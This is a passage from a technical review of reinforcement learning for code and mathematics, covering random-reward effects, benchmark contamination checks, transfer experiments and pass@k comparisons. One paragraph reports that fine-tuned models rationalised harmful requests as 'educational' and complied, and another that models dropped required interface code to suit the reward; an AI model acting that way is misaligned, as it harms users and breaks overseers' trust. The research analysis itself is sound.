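With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step calculations that mostly disappeared on ten-step ones, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500. The results support this conclusion, but the two experiments differ in more than leakage. This one uses much narrower tasks than MATH-500, and its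 correct reward is graded instead of pass/fail.

### Where the recall happens inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B that it was recalling memorised answers. As they trained the model with incorrect rewards, it became more confident of the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama got worse on both measures. Qwen's pattern is consistent with a model learning to go straight to stored answers.

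To find where the improvement came from, Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer. They identified layers 18 to 20 as the trigger for recall, then restored the original weights in part of those layers. On MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, the model scored 78% before training, 98% after it, and 86% with those weights restored. Restoring them had no effect on LiveMathBench scores.

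They also built an audit that weakens 50 of the neurons involved, but only when a detector in layer 19 signals likely recall. They applied it to 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The detector fired on 79 of them, and 19 answers became wrong again. The detector never fired on two recent sets, LiveMathBench and AIME 2025.

This is good evidence that recall contributes, but the other 109 answers passed the audit. The researchers' way of identifying leaked questions is also doubtful. They treat a question as leaked if the model went from wrong to right on it during training. This criterion is hard to reconcile with the 78% above and would include questions on which the model improved for other reasons. One of the two benchmarks they treat as contaminated, MinervaMath, appears almost uncontaminated in the partial-prompt test, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B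 reproduced the endings of only 0.37% of the benchmark's problems.

### Rival explanations

Clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update, is one proposed reason why random rewards would favour memorised answers even though they push a token's probability up as often as down. With a limit of 20%, an update gains nothing by moving a token's probability from 0.5 to above 0.6 or below 0.4. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping restrains only downward moves. Tokens that the model already favours therefore tend to become more likely, and Wu and colleagues found that the numbers in MATH-500 answers were mostly tokens that the model already favoured.

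Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested whether clipping causes the gains from random rewards by turning it off. Without clipping, random rewards often still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and with clipping the score sometimes fell. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. It reduced entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, and entropy rose without it. Scores could improve in either case, so neither clipping nor lower entropy seems to cause the gains.

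Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If m of G attempts are correct, they calculate the expected damage as

m × (G − m) / G

This is 4 when 8 of 16 attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but also 1.75 when only 2 are. It always equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given, so the remaining signal is zero on average. The formula may explain why a strong model is not harmed much, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model improves.

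Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model first trained on a stronger model's output improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 under random rewards before training broke down, so the effect is not limited to Qwen's mathematics models. It could still involve memorised answers, because the researchers report signs of contamination in both the original Llama model and the stronger model.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that leaked answers cannot explain. Using newly generated arithmetic word problems, they applied reinforcement learning to published copies of OLMo 2 from successive points in its training. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

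| Copy of OLMo 2 | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly after the switch to selected, task-focused data | not given | 26.8 |

The 26.8 is an average of very uneven results. Four of the eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four gained little or nothing on average. Later copies also often gained nothing.

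In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One run trained with random rewards still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model seems to have had a skill that it did not use reliably, and practising the right way of answering was sometimes enough to bring it out. This also fits the large effect of prompt format on Qwen.

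*Checking the Checkers* calls it an open question whether the gains come from recall of memorised answers or from skill the model already had but did not use, because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. Both could contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the benchmark. In either case, a higher score after training does not show that the model learned from the reward.

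### Checks for performance tasks

Nearly all of this evidence is from mathematics, and none of it concerns speed. Mao and colleagues did run their experiment on MBPP, a public set of short Python problems, and random rewards again helped later copies of the model more than earlier ones. They measured only correctness, and MBPP is old enough that its problems may have leaked into training data.

Recall may also work differently in performance engineering. A mathematics answer can be a single number, while a fast kernel is long and one misremembered line can break it. On the other hand, a model can benefit from remembering only part of a solution, such as a good way to divide a matrix into tiles. The same kinds of test still apply, with some changes:

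| Check | How to apply it to speed | Result that suggests a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Compare test tasks and their known fast solutions with the training data | Near-identical programs |
| Completion | Show the model the start of a known fast solution | It writes the rest word for word |
| Dates | Compare tasks from before and after the training data was collected | Lower scores on newer tasks |
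| Input sizes | Ask for new code for unusual sizes | The same code as for common sizes, with less speedup |
| Random rewards | Train a second copy with rewards assigned at random | It gains nearly as much |

The completion test has to give the model the start of the fast solution and check whether it produces the rest, because the slow program is usually already in the prompt. The test also needs a control, such as fast code published after the model's release, because much of any kernel is standard code that a model can predict without having seen that kernel.

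### Overlap between training and test tasks

Dai and colleagues made the most explicit overlap check among the kernel studies, removing training tasks that closely resembled KernelBench. Their tool compares PyTorch programs as trees that represent their structure, so a copy with renamed variables should still match. They also gave the agent no web search, so it could not look up published kernels. Baronio and colleagues made a simpler check on the sequences of operations in Kevin's new test tasks.

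Both checks compare training tasks with test tasks, so they protect against training on the test during reinforcement learning, but not against fast kernels in the pretraining data. The 90% similarity threshold is also a matter of judgement, because two programs can fall well below it and still need the same optimisation.

In compiler work, Fang and colleagues argue that LLM-VeriOpt could not have copied its wins from its training examples, but this argument has the same limit. SuperCoder probably has some protection against memorisation. Its test programs come from a public collection, but few people publish hand-optimised assembly for contest solutions, so the model had little to memorise.

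### Comparing older and newer tasks

LiveCodeBench records when each contest problem appeared, which makes the date test possible. Scores may also drop on newer problems because those problems are harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) controls for this with models whose training data is recent enough to cover every problem. If one model's score falls from 60% to 40% at its cutoff date and a control model's score falls from 80% to 70% at the same date, about half of the first model's 20-point drop probably reflects harder problems.

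Even then, the result can be unclear. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimated effect was 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The largest changes came two or three months before the model's cutoff, so the study does not claim to have detected leakage.

A model may have memorised answers even if its scores do not drop on problems published after its training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on the original problems published after their cutoffs, but this drop disappeared on the rewritten versions. This matters for kernel tasks because language models wrote many of those used for training and testing.

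The fact that a benchmark is public does not prove that a model has memorised its answers either. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) made small changes to the inputs of code benchmarks, on the assumption that a model relying on memory would then score much lower. Scores barely changed on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two public collections of software fixes that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data.

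GSO's tasks could in principle be split by the date of their expert patches. But all the patches predate the benchmark's 2025 release, so a model trained on data from 2026 has no newer tasks for comparison. For older models, the groups would be small, because GSO has 102 tasks.

### Asking for unusual sizes

Changing the input size can test either a finished kernel or the model that writes it. Lange and colleagues tested finished kernels this way, which Zhang and colleagues consider a measure of robustness rather than of the quality of the optimisation. A better test for memorised answers is to tell the model the new size and have it write a new kernel, and Zhang and colleagues' objection does not apply to that test.

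Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, tested for memorised answers in general models that had no special kernel training. They shrank KernelBench's inputs, in one case cutting matrices from thousands of rows and columns to a few hundred. The models wrote kernels in the intermediate language of TVM, a neural-network compiler, and the paper compared these with the kernels found by TVM's own search. The two were roughly level at the original sizes, but at the small sizes the search produced the faster kernel in 65–71% of cases.

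In a separate test, the researchers asked the models for CUDA kernels at ten sizes and recorded settings such as the tile size. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, whatever size the prompt specified, and telling the models to pay attention to the size made no difference. The fixed choices made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they would have been with the best settings.

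These models seem to reuse settings that are common in published code. This is more a memorised habit than a memorised answer, and it would help most on a benchmark with ordinary sizes. Redko and colleagues did not train any models, so their results do not show whether reinforcement learning strengthens or corrects the habit. Giving the same prompts to a model before and after kernel training would show which it does.

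### A random-reward control for speed

For speed, the simplest version of this control would shuffle the measured rewards within each group. If four attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and 2, the 2 goes to one of the four at random. The copy of the model trained on shuffled rewards sees the same tasks and the same spread of rewards, but gets no information about which program was fast. If ordinary training gains 14 points and the shuffled copy gains 10, that information added only about 4 points. Each version would need several runs, given how widely Mao and colleagues' results varied.

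A large gain in the shuffled copy would be a warning, although it could come from recall, a better answer format or skill the model already had but wasn't using. If the shuffled copy showed no gain, that would show that the real rewards mattered, but it would not rule out recall. Chambon and colleagues' comparison with standard RLVR has the same limitation.

### Does beating the expert rule out recall?

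Shetty and colleagues argue that GSO's measurements offer some protection against contamination, because a model that clearly beats the expert cannot simply have copied the expert's public patch. They think such results show generalisation.

A patch that runs faster than the expert's can't be a copy of it, but it could be a copy of a later version. Suppose an expert made a function three times as fast in 2022, and by 2024 another programmer had made it six times as fast as the original. A model that has memorised the 2024 version can submit it for the 2022 task, and its code will run twice as fast as the expert's. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's patch with later versions of the same file and with other projects that use the code.

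A model can also beat the expert with a general trick it has memorised, such as replacing a Python loop with one call to a fast library. Engineers do this too, and recognising where a known trick fits is a skill. But the result is weaker evidence of that skill if the model applies the same trick everywhere and the tasks happen to suit it.

Even the argument above does not apply to GSO's main score, because an exact copy of the expert's patch would pass the 95% threshold. Applying it would require reporting separately how often a model beats the expert by a clear margin, and checking that those patches are real optimisations.

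When GSO came out, the low scores suggested that models were not benefiting much from recalling memorised answers. Even when the prompt described the expert's strategy, o4-mini succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks. Scores have since risen too far to support that inference.

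## Experiments on transfer to new tasks, languages and tools

Transfer experiments train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. They are one way to tell whether the model has learned a skill or a narrow trick that stops working when the task changes. The change can be small, such as a new set of contest problems, or large, such as a ten-hour project with unfamiliar tools. Reinforcement learning's reputation for doing well on such tests rests largely on a 2025 study.

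### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and tested it under different rules. In the first task, a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a jack, the model can answer 3 × 10 − (2 + 4) under the training rule, but needs a different solution under the test rule, such as 4 × (11 − 3 − 2). The prompt always states the rule. The second task is navigating city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

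The table gives the success rate for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation, both in per cent and under the changed rules.

| Task | Start | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning helped every time and SFT hurt every time. (SFT still had a use, because the model needed some of it to produce answers in a format that reinforcement learning could score.)

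The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% looks too steep to come only from a failure to learn a general rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that the model had learned to ignore its instructions because they were the same in every training example. They repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which the test renamed the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" as numbers. SFT again failed. But when they gave the model the new instructions and scored its answers by the old ones, its success in Sokoban returned to nearly the level seen in training, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle. When they used random words for the moves during training, SFT coped with new names too.

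Two later studies found other ways that experiments can put supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at a disadvantage. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions. The model's coding had improved little after one pass through the data, but after eight passes its score on LiveCodeBench's contest problems had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. Scores on new kinds of task often dipped before they rose, so a short experiment could end while SFT's scores were at their lowest.

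Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT on different amounts of data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem. When SFT used the same total number of attempts, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. SFT on a mixture of solutions from two models did better still.

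The slogan is therefore too strong. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that poor transfer may reflect how researchers ran SFT rather than a limit of the method. But the rebuttals do not make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because they show only that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning found. Lin, Sang and colleagues took their worked solutions from a model that reinforcement learning had already trained on the same task, and 90% of the best mixture in the study by Hou and colleagues came from such a model.

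None of these studies measured running time. A claim that training for speed transfers needs evidence from speed tests, preferably including a comparison with a copy of the model trained by SFT on the same amount of data.

### New contest problems in the same language

The smallest change from training is a new set of similar problems. Chambon and colleagues tested their speed-trained models on LiveCodeBench, whose problems also require short Python programs. Its tests are too brief for time limits or rankings to work well, so they compared models in pairs. Each model wrote 20 programs per problem. For each model, they took the program of median speed among those that passed and added up its running time over all the tests. They then counted how often each model's program was faster, excluding draws. Two equally fast models would each win about 50% of the time.

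The table shows results for CWM 32B in per cent. Each win rate is against the same model after standard RLVR.

| Training | Correct, all problems | Correct, hard problems | Speed comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLVR | 56.4 | 29.8 | – |
| Better tests, reward for correctness only | 55.2 | 26.9 | 69.3 |
| Only tests that take humans under 0.5 seconds | 54.4 | 26.4 | 83.0 |
| Reward for ranking in the fastest 30% | 53.9 | 25.8 | 82.9 |

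A win rate of 83% on unfamiliar problems is good evidence that some of what the model learned carried over. However, the model in the second row, trained with better tests but no reward for ranking or shorter running time, still won 69.3%. More than half of the lead over an even split therefore came with the better tests. For Qwen 2.5 32B the two rows are almost level, at 72.5% with better tests and 72.9% with the top-30% reward. Two models can have the same win rate against a third and still differ in speed, because a program that is 1% faster counts as much as one that takes half the time. The extra benefit of the speed reward was large on problems from the training collection, but it is uncertain on LiveCodeBench because the published figures don't give the average speedup there.

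Correctness fell, mostly on hard problems, where CWM 32B went from 29.8% to about 26%. On easy problems it stayed at 98%. The better tests again account for much of the change, since correctness on hard problems had already dropped to 26.9% without any speed reward. Chambon and colleagues removed time limits from this check, so a very slow program counted as correct. They say that limits like those in real contests would favour their models, which is plausible, but they did not test this. They also found that with ten tries per problem, one of the speed-trained versions solved as many hard problems as the version trained with standard RLVR, so the model may have become less reliable on hard problems without losing the ability to solve them.

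The drop is about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of problems. It appears in all three trained models, which makes it more believable, although all three were tested on the same problems.

LiveCodeBench also revealed the models' tendency to remove class wrappers and other interface code. For some problems, the benchmark normally calls a function inside a class that the solution must define. The researchers avoided this difficulty by scoring programs through plain input and output, as in training, so the models faced new problems under conditions that still suited them. In a real software library, code that calls a missing class would fail.

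### A new benchmark, and one new language

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, covered more languages. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks from PerfCodeBench, a benchmark in C, C++, CUDA, Go, Java and Python. Each task comes with a slow baseline program and a fast one by an expert. Their reward grades failed programs by how far they got:

- −0.05 if the answer contains no usable program
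- 0 if the program does not compile
- 0.05 if it compiles but does not run
- 0.10 if it runs but gives wrong output

A correct program earns a reward for speed, based on how much of the distance to the expert it covers:

share = (baseline time − new time) / (baseline time − expert time), kept between 0 and 1

reward = share + 0.16 if faster than the baseline + 0.10 if at least as fast as the expert

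A correct program earns at least 0.15, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2. A correct program that takes 6 seconds saves half as much time as the expert's and earns 0.66. One that takes 2 seconds earns 1.26, and one that takes 12 earns 0.15. The formula puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale and, unlike rewards that simply add speed to correctness, gives wrong programs no credit for speed. However, it needs an expert solution for every task. When Jing and colleagues used GPT-5.4's correct programs as the target instead, the results were slightly worse.

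On 306 PerfCodeBench tasks from families absent from training, the share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%, and the share faster than the baseline rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. Much of the improvement came from writing code that compiles, as the number of programs that failed to compile fell from 266 to 131. A copy trained with a reward for correctness alone was correct on 50.0% of the tasks but faster than the baseline on only 31.7%.

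These 306 tasks come in families, and the model tended to solve a whole family or none of it, so they are not 306 independent tests. Ten families account for 141 of its 167 correct programs. This may explain why removing the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered the share of correct programs from 54.6% to 39.9%, a loss of 45 tasks. It is hard to see why such a small bonus would affect correctness so much, but failing on three families of 16 tasks would produce a loss of about that size. Each version had one training run, so some of these differences may be luck.

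The transfer test used EffiBench-X, a separate benchmark, in C++, Python, Java, Go and JavaScript. Correctness changed little. On problems that the model solved both before and after training, the trained model's programs were 3.9% faster by geometric mean and won 57.9% of the comparisons. Training on running time alone gave a 1.1% speedup and a 50.9% win rate, which is almost no change.

The 3.9% gain on EffiBench-X is small compared with the results on PerfCodeBench, where the programs that beat the baseline had a median speedup of 4.77×. The two figures have different baselines, but most of what the model learned on PerfCodeBench does not seem to have helped on EffiBench-X. Jing and colleagues call the transfer modest and do not claim statistical significance. Whether the 57.9% win rate could be due to chance depends on how many problems both versions solved, which is missing from the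 results table. If the versions were equally fast, the win rate would usually fall within 10 points of 50% on 100 problems and within 5 points on 400.

There is also no transfer result for the copy trained on correctness alone. Given the LiveCodeBench results, that comparison would be the most useful one to add, because correctness training might have produced a similar gain. Only one of the five test languages, JavaScript, was new to the training, and the results don't separate it from the others. The experiment is therefore better evidence about new problems than about new languages.

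### Recombining skills and finding new methods

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) generated their own tasks to control more carefully how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. In one group of tasks, the model writes a program that simulates a ball bouncing inside a polygon and reports its exact position at a given time. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 basic tasks of six types, including tasks with rotating containers, moving containers, gravity or several balls. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The researchers then tested the trained model on three kinds of change to the tasks.

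The trained model solved fewer new tasks as difficulty increased. It solved 70–85% of tasks at the basic level, 50–75% of slightly harder ones, 15–50% at medium difficulty and under 10% of the hard ones.

The model combined separately trained skills better than one might expect. For example, it trained on tasks with moving containers and tasks with gravity, and was then tested on tasks with both. On three such combinations it solved 60–70% of the tasks, compared with almost none before training. Sun and colleagues think this kind of transfer is easier in programming than in mathematics, because a program can often combine two skills by including the code for both.

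The model failed almost completely on tasks meant to require a different method. In one of these tasks, the starting conditions make the ball repeat the same path forever, such as straight up and down. An accurate general simulator should handle a ball that moves vertically, so this task may not require a different method. The failures may partly show that the learned programs were fragile in unusual cases.

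These experiments measured correctness, not speed, but a similar division probably exists in performance work. Fusing two operations while also choosing good tile sizes combines known skills, while replacing an algorithm with a fundamentally better one may require a new skill. The cases where Chambon and colleagues' speed-trained model beat standard RLVR fit this pattern. The judging model labeled 34% of them as small optimizations, such as avoiding temporary copies of data, and only 1% as a full change of algorithm.

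Another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that transfer depends more on what two tasks have in common than on how hard they are. The tasks used a puzzle language for sorting robots by strips of coloured tape, and the target task was to recognise strips containing a certain sequence of colours. One copy of the model was first trained on matching colour patterns, and another on equally difficult tasks that treated the colours as digits of a number. When both were then trained on the target task, the first copy mastered it and the second made little progress. By analogy, training on memory-bound kernels might help with other memory-bound kernels and do little for kernels limited by arithmetic, but no kernel study covered so far has tested this.

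### Other GPUs and kernel languages

Kernel researchers have rarely tested transfer across hardware, even though a good kernel often depends on one chip's memory and caches. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained and tested Dr. Kernel on NVIDIA's H100, so their results can't show whether the model learned to optimise kernels in general or just what works on an H100.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes one of the few tests across GPUs, in which kernels that a trained system had optimised on AMD's MI325 were run on the older MI250. The paper interprets the result as a sign that the model learns general principles, such as keeping data close to where the chip uses it, while still benefiting from checks on AMD's own software. But the experiment tests whether the kernels transfer, not whether the model's knowledge does. A model could know how to optimise for both chips and still have written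 kernels that suit only the first, and a kernel could run well on both because the chips are similar.

To test whether the model itself transfers, researchers would ask it to write new kernels for a GPU absent from its training and compare the results with those of the model before fine-tuning. Suppose training raised the share of fast kernels by 20 percentage points on the original GPU. A rise of 18 points on the new GPU would mean that most of the gain had transferred, while a rise of only 3 points would mean that most of what the model had learned was specific to the original GPU. There is some reason to expect poor transfer, since Redko and colleagues found that general models kept choosing the same few tile sizes whatever the input.

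Tests across kernel languages are also scarce. *MetaKernelBench* (2026) studies a related question without training any model. A model solves a problem in one kernel language and writes down what it learned as a "skill", then solves the same problem in another language with and without these notes. Four of six models did better with the notes in both directions, but every model did worse with them on some problems. The notes helped more often when the first solution was better than the model's unaided solution in the second language. Evidently, both useful knowledge about a kernel and bad decisions can carry over between languages. The benchmark does not test whether reinforcement learning in CUDA makes a model better at Triton.

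### Unfamiliar harnesses and longer projects

In the broadest transfer experiment, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 general software tasks. Of these, 1,000 change existing software and 700 are carried out through a command line. They made one pass over the tasks, with no SFT stage. The reward was the share of requested checks passed and did not measure speed. Attempts at changing existing software scored zero if they broke existing behaviour, a rule that didn't apply to the command-line tasks because they have no existing behaviour to protect.

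The researchers tested the model on six benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro tests fixing existing software, DeepSWE tests adding new features, the three versions of Terminal-Bench test command-line work, and SWE-Marathon tests building whole systems, with tasks that can take an agent up to ten hours. An asterisk marks benchmarks released after the researchers had collected the training tasks. Scores are in per cent, and p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions of the model were equally good.

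| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE* | 113 | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 | 43.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3* | 74 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4* | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon* | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 | 0.089 |

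Individually, these results are not very strong. Three of the six are significant at p < 0.05, without correcting for the six tests. DeepSWE would also be significant (p = 0.008) if the baseline were the researchers' own run of the untrained model, which scored 26.5%, instead of the public score of 31.0%.

The results are much more convincing together. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so Mehta and colleagues counted the two as one and pooled the five separate sets of tasks. The average gain was 7 points (95% interval 3 to 11, p < 0.001). For the three sets released after they had collected the training data, p was 0.004. They also chose in advance which version of the model to test and did not tune the training on any of the benchmarks, so they could not pick a lucky result.

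These probabilities account for the chance variation that comes from testing on a limited number of tasks, but not for variation between training runs, because there was only one. The tests support the claim that this trained model is better than the original, but they are weaker evidence that the same training method would work again.

Evidence for transfer to new harnesses is weaker than it looks in the table. The model was trained in a simple loop modelled on mini-swe-agent, the harness for four of the six benchmarks. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon used a different one. The "before" score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from another organisation's runs, and scores can differ between runs even with the same model and harness, as DeepSWE's two baselines of 31.0% and 26.5% show. Still, the 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would be large to explain that way. The gain on SWE-Marathon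 is four tasks out of 20. Running one benchmark before and after training, with both a familiar and an unfamiliar harness, would separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks.

### Working habits or knowledge?

Mehta and colleagues also compared the model's behavior on the same tasks before and after training. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE were mostly close to correct. The median one passed 86% of the checks for the new feature, and 84% of them broke nothing that had worked before. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that training taught it to complete its solutions.

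One task listed 20 requirements for a web application. The untrained model built almost all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 checks. The trained model passed all 137. In another task, a new feature had to work for functions with and without names, but the untrained model wrote code for only one kind and tested only that kind. In a third, the untrained model removed unwanted movement from a website's pages partly by deleting components it was supposed to keep.

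The last kind of failure is poor checking. For a two-dimensional physics problem, the untrained model assumed one dimension was enough, then tested its program against data built on the same assumption. The trained model started from a two-dimensional solution it could write down exactly, worked out the input that would produce it, and used the pair as an independent test. On SWE-Marathon, the trained model had to write a decompressor without any example files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor to make some.

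The training tasks did not include physics solvers or file compression, so habits probably transferred more than knowledge did. The trained model also needed fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98. But the researchers chose their examples from tasks that only the trained model had solved, which was bound to make its behaviour look better. They do not report how often each habit appeared across all tasks, or what went wrong on tasks that only the untrained model solved. The figures on near misses cover only DeepSWE. The untrained model solved one task on Terminal-Bench 3 and none on Terminal-Bench 4, and poor habits may not be the only reason.

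The study comes from researchers at Surge AI, which sells training data and supplied the 1,700 tasks. The company's involvement does not make the scores wrong, and it was open about which results were not statistically significant, but it is a reason to want a comparison with the same model trained for as long on cheaper, automatically generated tasks. The study lacks one, so nobody can tell how much of the gain depended on tasks written by experts. According to Mehta and colleagues, the company's earlier work found that training on office tasks, with no programming, raised another model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. If so, general practice at long tasks may be a large part of the benefit.

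Similar habits would be useful in performance engineering, because an engineer who speeds up a program also has to preserve its behaviour and find inputs that could expose a mistake. But a model can have those habits and still be unable to identify why a loop is slow, and most of the benchmarks here do not test the ability to speed up code. Running GSO or SWE-fficiency before and after this training would show whether the habits help with speed.

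### What specialised training can cost

Transfer can also be negative, when training on one task makes a model worse at another. Chambon and colleagues' models lost some accuracy on hard problems and stopped writing interface code that other software may need. The researchers attribute the second problem partly to a reward that did not require such code and partly, for the Qwen models, to the lack of instruction-following examples in the earlier SFT. They suggest either adding instruction-following training or requiring programs to keep the expected interface.

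Average scores can hide such losses. On PerfCodeBench, the model that Jing and colleagues trained for speed solved 14 more tasks than the copy trained for correctness alone. It solved 34 tasks that the copy did not, but missed 20 that the copy solved.

The losses can extend well beyond programming. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long mathematical reasoning made models better at reasoning but less likely to refuse harmful requests. The models wrote in their reasoning that a request was for educational purposes, then complied. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning did much less damage. Reinforcement learning may also do less damage, since studies reviewed by Lin, Sang and colleagues found that it changes a model less than SFT does and causes less forgetting. But reinforcement learning for faster code often follows an SFT stage, so the model can show the effects of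 both.

The main tests in both speed-training experiments cover only code, so they cannot reveal a loss of this kind. Jing and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter. Users can avoid any such loss by switching the adapter off for other work.

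## Before and after training: new solutions or better odds

Suppose a model writes a fast program for some task in one of every 50 attempts, and after reinforcement learning it does so in half of its attempts. Sampling the original model a few hundred times and timing the results could also have produced such a program, so training has only improved the odds. If the original model almost never writes such a program, training has added a solution. A rise in pass@1 doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers also compare pass@k before and after training at large k, where each task gets many attempts.

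### Two curves that cross

Take 100 invented problems. The untrained model succeeds in 5% of its attempts on 80 of them and never on the other 20. The trained model succeeds half the time on 60 of those 80 and never on the rest. The usual pass@k formula gives these scores in per cent:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 32.1 | 59.9 |
| 30 | 62.8 | 60.0 |
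| 100 | 79.5 | 60.0 |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants a single program, and at ten attempts it still scores nearly twice as high as the untrained model. The untrained model takes the lead at 28 attempts. The trained model solves no problem that the untrained model couldn't, and it no longer solves 20 that the untrained model could. A lead at k = 10 therefore does not show that training added solutions.

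In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after standard RLVR and found such crossings in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the version of a 32-billion-parameter model before RLVR scored about 9 points higher than the trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

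The programming results are the most relevant to performance engineering. The curves for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which another group had trained on 12,000 programming problems, followed the same pattern as those in mathematics. Luck is unlikely to explain this pattern, because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's answers were new to the untrained one. The untrained model could solve almost all the competition problems that the trained model could. It also gave the trained model's answers about as high a probability as its own most typical answers, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model that had imitated solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored higher than the model it was trained from at every k. They conclude that current RLVR selects among solutions a model already has,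 while imitation can bring in new ones. They leave open whether longer training, better exploration or practice over several turns would change this.

The difference between a new solution and a rare one is a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. "New" can only mean too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts. A solution that appears in 0.1% of attempts has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 0.1% to 1%, that chance rises to 92%. Pass@256 can therefore rise a lot even if training has only made existing solutions more likely.

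### Lucky guesses at large k

The answer to a mathematics problem is often a small whole number, which a model can guess given enough attempts. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object to large-k comparisons for this reason in *BEYOND PASS@k*. One of their test sets has only 30 different answers, so guessing among them at random would find the right one within 100 attempts 97% of the time. The untrained model solved every problem in that set when it had 8,192 attempts.

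They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's attempts are correct. In the invented example, the untrained model scores 80% at τ = 0.05 and zero at τ = 0.2, while the trained model scores 60% at both. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this measure:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Pass@1 gives every success rate τ the same weight, whereas pass@256 puts half its weight on success rates below 0.3%, so it mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

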